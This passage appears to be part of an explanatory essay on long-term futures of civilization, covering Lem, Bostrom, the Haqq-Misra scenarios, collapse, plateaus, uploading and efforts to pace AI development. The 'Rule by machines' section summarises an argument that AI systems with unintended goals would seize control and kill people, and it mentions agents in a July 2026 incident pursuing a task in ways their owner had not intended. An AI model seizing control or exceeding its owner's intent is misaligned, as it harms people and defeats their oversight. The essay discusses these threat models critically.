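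A win requires information channels that can grow without limit. In Lem's view, artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because they would leave the structure of science unchanged. He considers two changes that go further.

One possibility Lem considers is the intelligence amplifier, an idea he credits to Ashby. It would multiply intelligence as a crane multiplies a worker's strength, and might reach an IQ of 10,000. A program written in advance would limit the machine to what its designer could think of, so the amplifier would have to be a "black box" that gives good answers by a method nobody knows. Lem compares this to a person who jumps over a ditch without being able to write down the mathematics of the jump. The comparison leaves out the difficulty of checking the answer, which might take a second amplifier, whereas a jumper knows at once whether he is across.

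The other change is the information farm, which Lem calls the only idea that could achieve a full victory. He thinks knowledge could grow outside any brain because heredity already works this way. Living things have accumulated information in their genes about how to build an eye or fight an infection, without anyone working it out. Chemists now use a modest version called directed evolution. They make thousands of random variants of an enzyme, keep the ones that work best and repeat the process. This can produce a useful enzyme that nobody can fully explain. But chemists still have to decide what the enzyme should do and test whether it does it, so the method speeds up finding answers more than choosing questions.

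A civilization that settles for a draw stops trying to keep up with nature. It encloses itself in an artificial world, where it produces its own kind of information. Lem calls this "encystment". He imagines a civilization that has enough energy for millions of years and realizes that nature will never run out of things to discover. It chooses encystment over a science so specialized that it falls apart. Lem considers this realistic because, unlike a perpetual motion machine, it breaks no law of nature.

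Whether this counts as a draw depends on what people value. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that ethical theories disagree about whether deception matters if life is pleasant. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against an "experience machine" that would feed people satisfying but false experiences, while the economist Yew-Kwang Ng values accurate knowledge only as far as it improves welfare. In practice, the shell must also survive in the ordinary universe, so someone or something must repair its power supply and watch for asteroids. If the inhabitants no longer study the outside world, they have to trust machines to do it.

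A civilization that manages neither a win nor a draw can no longer study everything. It concentrates on a few directions, then gives some of those up as they run short of people. Suppose a world has 10,000 fields with 1,000 scientists in each, and the number of possible fields doubles every 30 years while the total number of scientists stays the same. If a field needs at least 100 people to make progress, after a century there are just enough scientists to cover every field. Fifty years later, more than two-thirds of the possible fields must be left without scientists.

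Lem counts this specialization as a defeat. Fields depend on one another, so a planner who cuts back physics also harms chemistry and medicine, including research the planner meant to protect. A specialized civilization might survive changes in its star but die in an epidemic, or it might stop studying history and lose knowledge of its past. People also have to decide which fields to abandon centuries before they learn the consequences, and by then the decision is hard to undo. As the civilization loses options, its members lose freedom, and the authorities may have to limit births or people's choice of profession.

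Lem expects such a society to go through rises and declines over hundreds of years. He also writes, a little inconsistently, that civilizations, unlike animal species, can fully reverse their specialization. His example is the Cold War arms build-up, which he compares to the enormous jaws and armour of Mesozoic reptiles. He thinks people could undo it by uniting politically. A treaty could end specialization that politicians had caused, but it would not fix a shortage of scientists.

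### Bostrom's four families

Lem's outcomes all begin with a shortage of scientists. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, is more general and sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He defines posthumanity as a radical change in the human condition, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy of more than 500 years, or nearly complete control over what most people see and feel. Lem's artificial world would probably meet the last condition, so his compromise would count as posthumanity under Bostrom's definition.

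Some estimates of the risk of extinction are high. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 per cent over the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom warns that these figures may be biased, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

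Bostrom argues that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilization is to stay between extinction and posthumanity. Endless collapse and recovery would need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but too weak to kill everyone. If each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction or posthumanity, the chance that the pattern continues through 20 cycles is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and the chance that it continues through 100 is about 0.003 per cent.

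He thinks a plateau could last somewhat longer but doubts it would be permanent. A plateau at today's level would mean change stopped when it was unusually fast. He considers three possible causes of a plateau at a higher level. The laws of nature don't seem to rule out a posthuman condition. If people could divide the work into manageable steps, difficulty would only delay it. Obstacles could block it permanently only if they stopped biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike.

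People might also choose to stop the growth of technology and knowledge. But every country and underground movement would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing the decision could also defeat its purpose, since a government able to watch everyone or control their motives would itself have transformed human life.

This reasoning relies on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide, unless research effectively ceases. Lem's lottery argument suggests the opposite, because if people abandon a field, the discoveries it would have led to may never be made. Lem has the better case over a century or two, when one missed discovery can matter a great deal. Over 100,000 years, people would have many chances to reopen the field, which favours Bostrom if there are still enough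 researchers to do it.

Baum and colleagues also use four classes: a continued status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, and expansion beyond the Earth. They consider a lasting status quo unlikely, if only because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. Their classes can overlap, since a new technology could lead to catastrophe or help people settle in space. They look closely at what survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, which Bostrom mostly leaves out.

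### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, wanted to know what signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets, so they worked out what Earth could be like in a thousand years. They combined 16 sets of economic, political and social systems with 360 sets of technological features, which gave 5,760 possible worlds. They removed inconsistent ones, such as a world with a single ruler and no hierarchy. That left 33, of which they judged 16 coherent, and they merged similar cases to get ten. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments and descriptions with some mistakes, and the researchers made the final judgements.

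| Scenario | Society | Yearly growth in energy use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Brother is Watching | One ruler rations scarce resources | 0.12% |
| Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources | 0.26% |
| Golden Age | Resources are abundant and power is widely shared | None |
| Living with the Land | People live by subsistence after high technology has passed | None |
| Transhumanism | People enjoy abundance and many enhance their bodies | None |
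| Sword of Damocles | Fragile technology keeps whole planets habitable | 0.35% |
| Restoration | People use simple local technology after a collapse | None |
| Ouroboros | Oligarchs rule between repeated collapses | Rises and falls |
| Deus Ex Machina | Thinking machines leave the Earth and fill the solar system | 0.98% |
| Out of Eden | Opponents of technology keep the Earth, supporters live in space | None |

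Four scenarios grow, three level off, two are stable after a collapse and one oscillates. Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn that these counts don't indicate how likely each outcome is. They assumed from the start that people would neither die out nor evolve into new species.

The growth rates reflect only population growth, because the researchers multiplied each population by 75 gigajoules per person per year, enough for a good life today, and assumed that greater needs and greater efficiency would cancel out. This helps explain why only the scenario led by machines grows quickly, since machines can multiply without raising children. Even in that scenario, energy use takes about 71 years to double.

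Actual energy use has grown faster than that, by a little under 2 per cent a year over the past half-century. At 2 per cent, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 460 years. Unless people or machines expand far into space, growth will have to slow well before the thousand years are over. A follow-up study of limits to growth, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), finds that all ten of its scenarios stay below a "luminosity limit", a ceiling that depends on a star's light. It suggests that a civilization could spread using less energy than earlier writers assumed.

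Another follow-up, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), simulated each scenario 200 times with random variations. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed. Big Brother is Watching collapsed nearly ten times on average and Sword of Damocles four or five times, and both first collapsed within about 210 years. The machines of Deus Ex Machina lasted until about year 689, then suffered several interruptions. Three of the four worlds that grow in the original study thus broke down repeatedly. The survival of Golden Age and Out of Eden is less informative, because the modellers had described both as free of scarcity and expected them to survive.

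### Decline to a simpler society

As Tainter argued, a society may shed much of its complexity if the burden of maintaining it outweighs the benefits. The American writer John Michael Greer added a feedback loop in *How Civilizations Fall* (2005). A society that can't maintain everything it has built starts to consume its own capital, for example by stripping one railway for parts to run another. It then produces less, so it can maintain even less.

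People can also lose knowledge while money is plentiful. Until about 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material for American nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When engineers needed more in the 2000s, most of the staff had left and few records remained. The new batches failed until the engineers discovered that modern purification was removing an essential impurity from the ingredients. The original makers hadn't known the material depended on it. Recovering the process took years, even for a rich government with samples of the finished product.

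A decline would eventually end the problem the forecast describes, because a simpler society has less to absorb, check and steer. But it would also do terrible harm. Living with the Land supports about 400 million people, roughly a twentieth of today's population.

The main objection is that people would probably rebuild. Bostrom points out that every collapse so far has been local and that other societies carried on. Even after a global catastrophe, Baum and colleagues expect farming to survive or return, because survivors would have seeds, libraries and the knowledge that farming works. Its return might depend on the climate. People have had roughly modern minds for 250,000 to 300,000 years, a period with three warm intervals between ice ages, but farming began only in the latest one. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that one success in three intervals is too little data for a calculation.

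Baum and colleagues are less confident that survivors would rebuild industry, which began only once, in Britain, and may have needed an unusual combination of cheap energy, expensive labour and scientific culture. The most easily extracted coal and oil would be gone, but survivors could use wind and water power and collect refined metal from ruined cities. Baum and colleagues tentatively expect later civilizations to be smaller. They drew some of their probability curves by hand to show their uncertainty.

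### A stable plateau

The Golden Age scenario resembles the plateau that the British philosopher John Stuart Mill hoped for in 1848. He thought people could keep improving morally and culturally after the economy and population stopped growing, and that they would improve more easily once they no longer had to struggle to get ahead.

Charles Jones, whose model of ideas and growth also describes runaway progress, explained in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) how a shrinking population could bring growth to a halt. In many countries women have fewer than two children on average, so the population will eventually shrink, and the number of researchers with it. If that number falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to only 1/0.01, or 100, years of work at today's level. Knowledge then approaches a ceiling, even with no ban on research and plenty left to discover. Living standards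 level off while the population keeps shrinking.

This answers part of Bostrom's argument, because people would not have to agree to stop. It could still fail if birth rates recovered or if groups with large families became a bigger share of the population. A more immediate objection is that machines could replace the missing researchers. Lem's reply that machines only postpone the crisis doesn't help much here, because a population falling by 1 per cent a year halves in about 70 years, and machines could delay the ceiling for far longer than that.

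### Rule by machines

If machines take over most research and administration, people might live well under their care, become marginal, or disappear. In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected automated companies to support a retired human population through taxes, as long as laws compelled them to. In Deus Ex Machina, the machines instead leave people technological "gifts" that end scarcity on Earth. Because people depend on the law in the first case and on the machines' generosity in the second, they are secure only if they can get a decision reversed when the care goes wrong.

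People could become marginal even if no machine intends to harm them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960 because tractors and trucks did the same work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can vote and own land. They can use their political power before they lose their economic value, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that they will use it too late.

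In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman machines would kill everyone. Companies train AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so a system may end up pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to take control, and people would die as a side effect.

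Lem dismissed a revolt of the machines as a medieval myth in technical dress. This is a good reply to stories in which machines feel resentment, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a machine that pursues a goal effectively. Their argument is weaker when it moves from claiming that such a machine could wipe out humanity to claiming that it almost certainly would. It requires that training produces lasting goals that conflict with human survival, that testers fail to notice them, and that the system becomes powerful enough to defeat everyone, including people using other AI systems. The agents in the July 2026 incident pursued their task in ways their owner had not intended, but they didn't show that they could resist being switched off for long.

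### People changed to keep up

Others hope to raise human capacity directly. Longer lives, for example, would ease the burden of knowledge. According to Bostrom, a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. Someone who reaches the frontier of a field at 31 loses little if their career then lasts for centuries. Lem thought people might eventually achieve near-immortality, but only by giving up their natural bodies.

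Biological methods of raising intelligence are probably too slow to keep up. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by up to 11.5 points, if geneticists could predict the trait almost perfectly. Ehud Karavani and colleagues found in 2019 that the predictors then available would give about 2.5 points. Each generation also takes 25 to 30 years to grow up. If published research doubles every 15 years, it grows three- to fourfold in that time. Brain implants could arrive sooner, but a faster connection to a computer doesn't help much if the person still thinks slowly.

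Uploading, the method Bostrom considers most closely, would avoid this limit. Technicians would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons with software, and run the result on a powerful computer. If the scan was detailed enough, they would need some understanding of how neurons work, but perhaps not of how a brain thinks. They could then copy an uploaded expert in minutes or hours, and faster hardware would make each copy think faster.

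A thousand uploaded copies of one reviewer could check far more proofs than she could alone, but they would share her blind spots, much as two AI systems with similar training miss the same errors. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person or a new one with her memories. For people who are not uploaded, the main objection is that uploads might leave them as far behind as any other machine would, in which case humans could handle the technology only if uploads count as human.

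### Slowing down on purpose

People could also try to reduce the load instead of adapting to it. Joy, the computer scientist whom Brown and Duguid criticized, proposed this in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He worried that individuals and small groups might one day be able to misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. Some products of these three technologies could also copy themselves. He concluded that people should practise "relinquishment", which means giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

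Joy cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave them up in 1969, and governments agreed on an international ban in 1972. But the ban had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. If a state could hide work on that scale, a ban on research that needs only a small laboratory would be extremely difficult to enforce. Kurzweil replied that people should give up only specific dangerous applications, because broad bans would drive research underground and deprive people of its benefits.

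In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. For instance, governments could fund vaccines and disease monitoring before methods for designing viruses become widely available. By the formula for when load overtakes capacity, slowing only the load gains more time than slowing both. In the example with a fourfold margin, load catches up with capacity after 15 years. Halving both growth rates extends this to 30 years, while halving only the load's growth rate extends it to 60.

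A pause helps less. If the load stops growing for two years while capacity keeps growing as before, the load overtakes capacity in year 18 instead of year 15.

Researchers can't always separate protective technologies from dangerous ones. A method for predicting how a virus will mutate could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Training AI systems on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people, which drew more money into the race to develop AI.

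In 2026 the idea of a controlled pace gained support within the AI industry itself. It is the theme of an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

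Admitting evaluators was the easiest step because a company can do it without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators help people check AI systems but don't slow development by themselves. Coordination is harder, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Competitors who agree to limit development may also break competition law unless a government permits it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested within days that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. Companies paused training for weeks in 2026, but that doesn't show they would hold back for years while a rival caught up.

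Pacing requires much less than the global and permanent halt that Bostrom thought implausible, because it only has to last until checking and safeguards improve. AI is also easier to monitor than the technologies Joy feared, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centres that other governments can see and chips that come from a few suppliers. Monitoring may become harder as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take only about 1,200 in four years.

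Delay also does harm, because some of the roughly 60 million people who die each year would live longer if medical research went faster. Baum and colleagues show that the long-term loss depends on what eventually stops growth. Suppose civilization doubles in size every 20 years and a slowdown sets it back 20 years. If growth ends at a fixed ceiling, civilization reaches the same size 20 years later. If growth ends on a fixed date, civilization remains half as large as it would have been.

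In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued instead for caution. He calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it reduced the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point, because the resources of the universe will last for billions of years. His calculation gives almost no extra weight to people who are alive now and would die during the delay. Someone who cares mainly about those people would accept only a much shorter delay, and only if it made a catastrophe in their lifetimes substantially less likely.

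### Decisions that cannot wait

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what people should do if technological progress can't be slowed. If a century of discoveries arrived in a decade and political events sped up equally, leaders would have about 31 hours to resolve a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, and they would still need to sleep during that time.

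MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many difficult problems can be left to the advanced AI systems that would exist by then. They make an exception for problems where the danger would come before those systems could help, or where an early choice would rule out later ones. For example, if a small group uses AI to seize power, better advice a year later is of little use to everyone else. They also want people to consider early who may claim resources in space and how to treat digital minds if these turn out to have interests of their own.

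The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows why it can be easier to reach an agreement early. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to claim the Moon as territory two and a half years before anyone landed there, when neither could be sure of arriving first. But the treaty doesn't clearly settle whether companies may own what they mine, and in 2015 the United States passed a law allowing its citizens to own it. Governments could set a date to renegotiate the rules once they know more, although anyone who has profited from the gaps by then will have a reason to keep them open.
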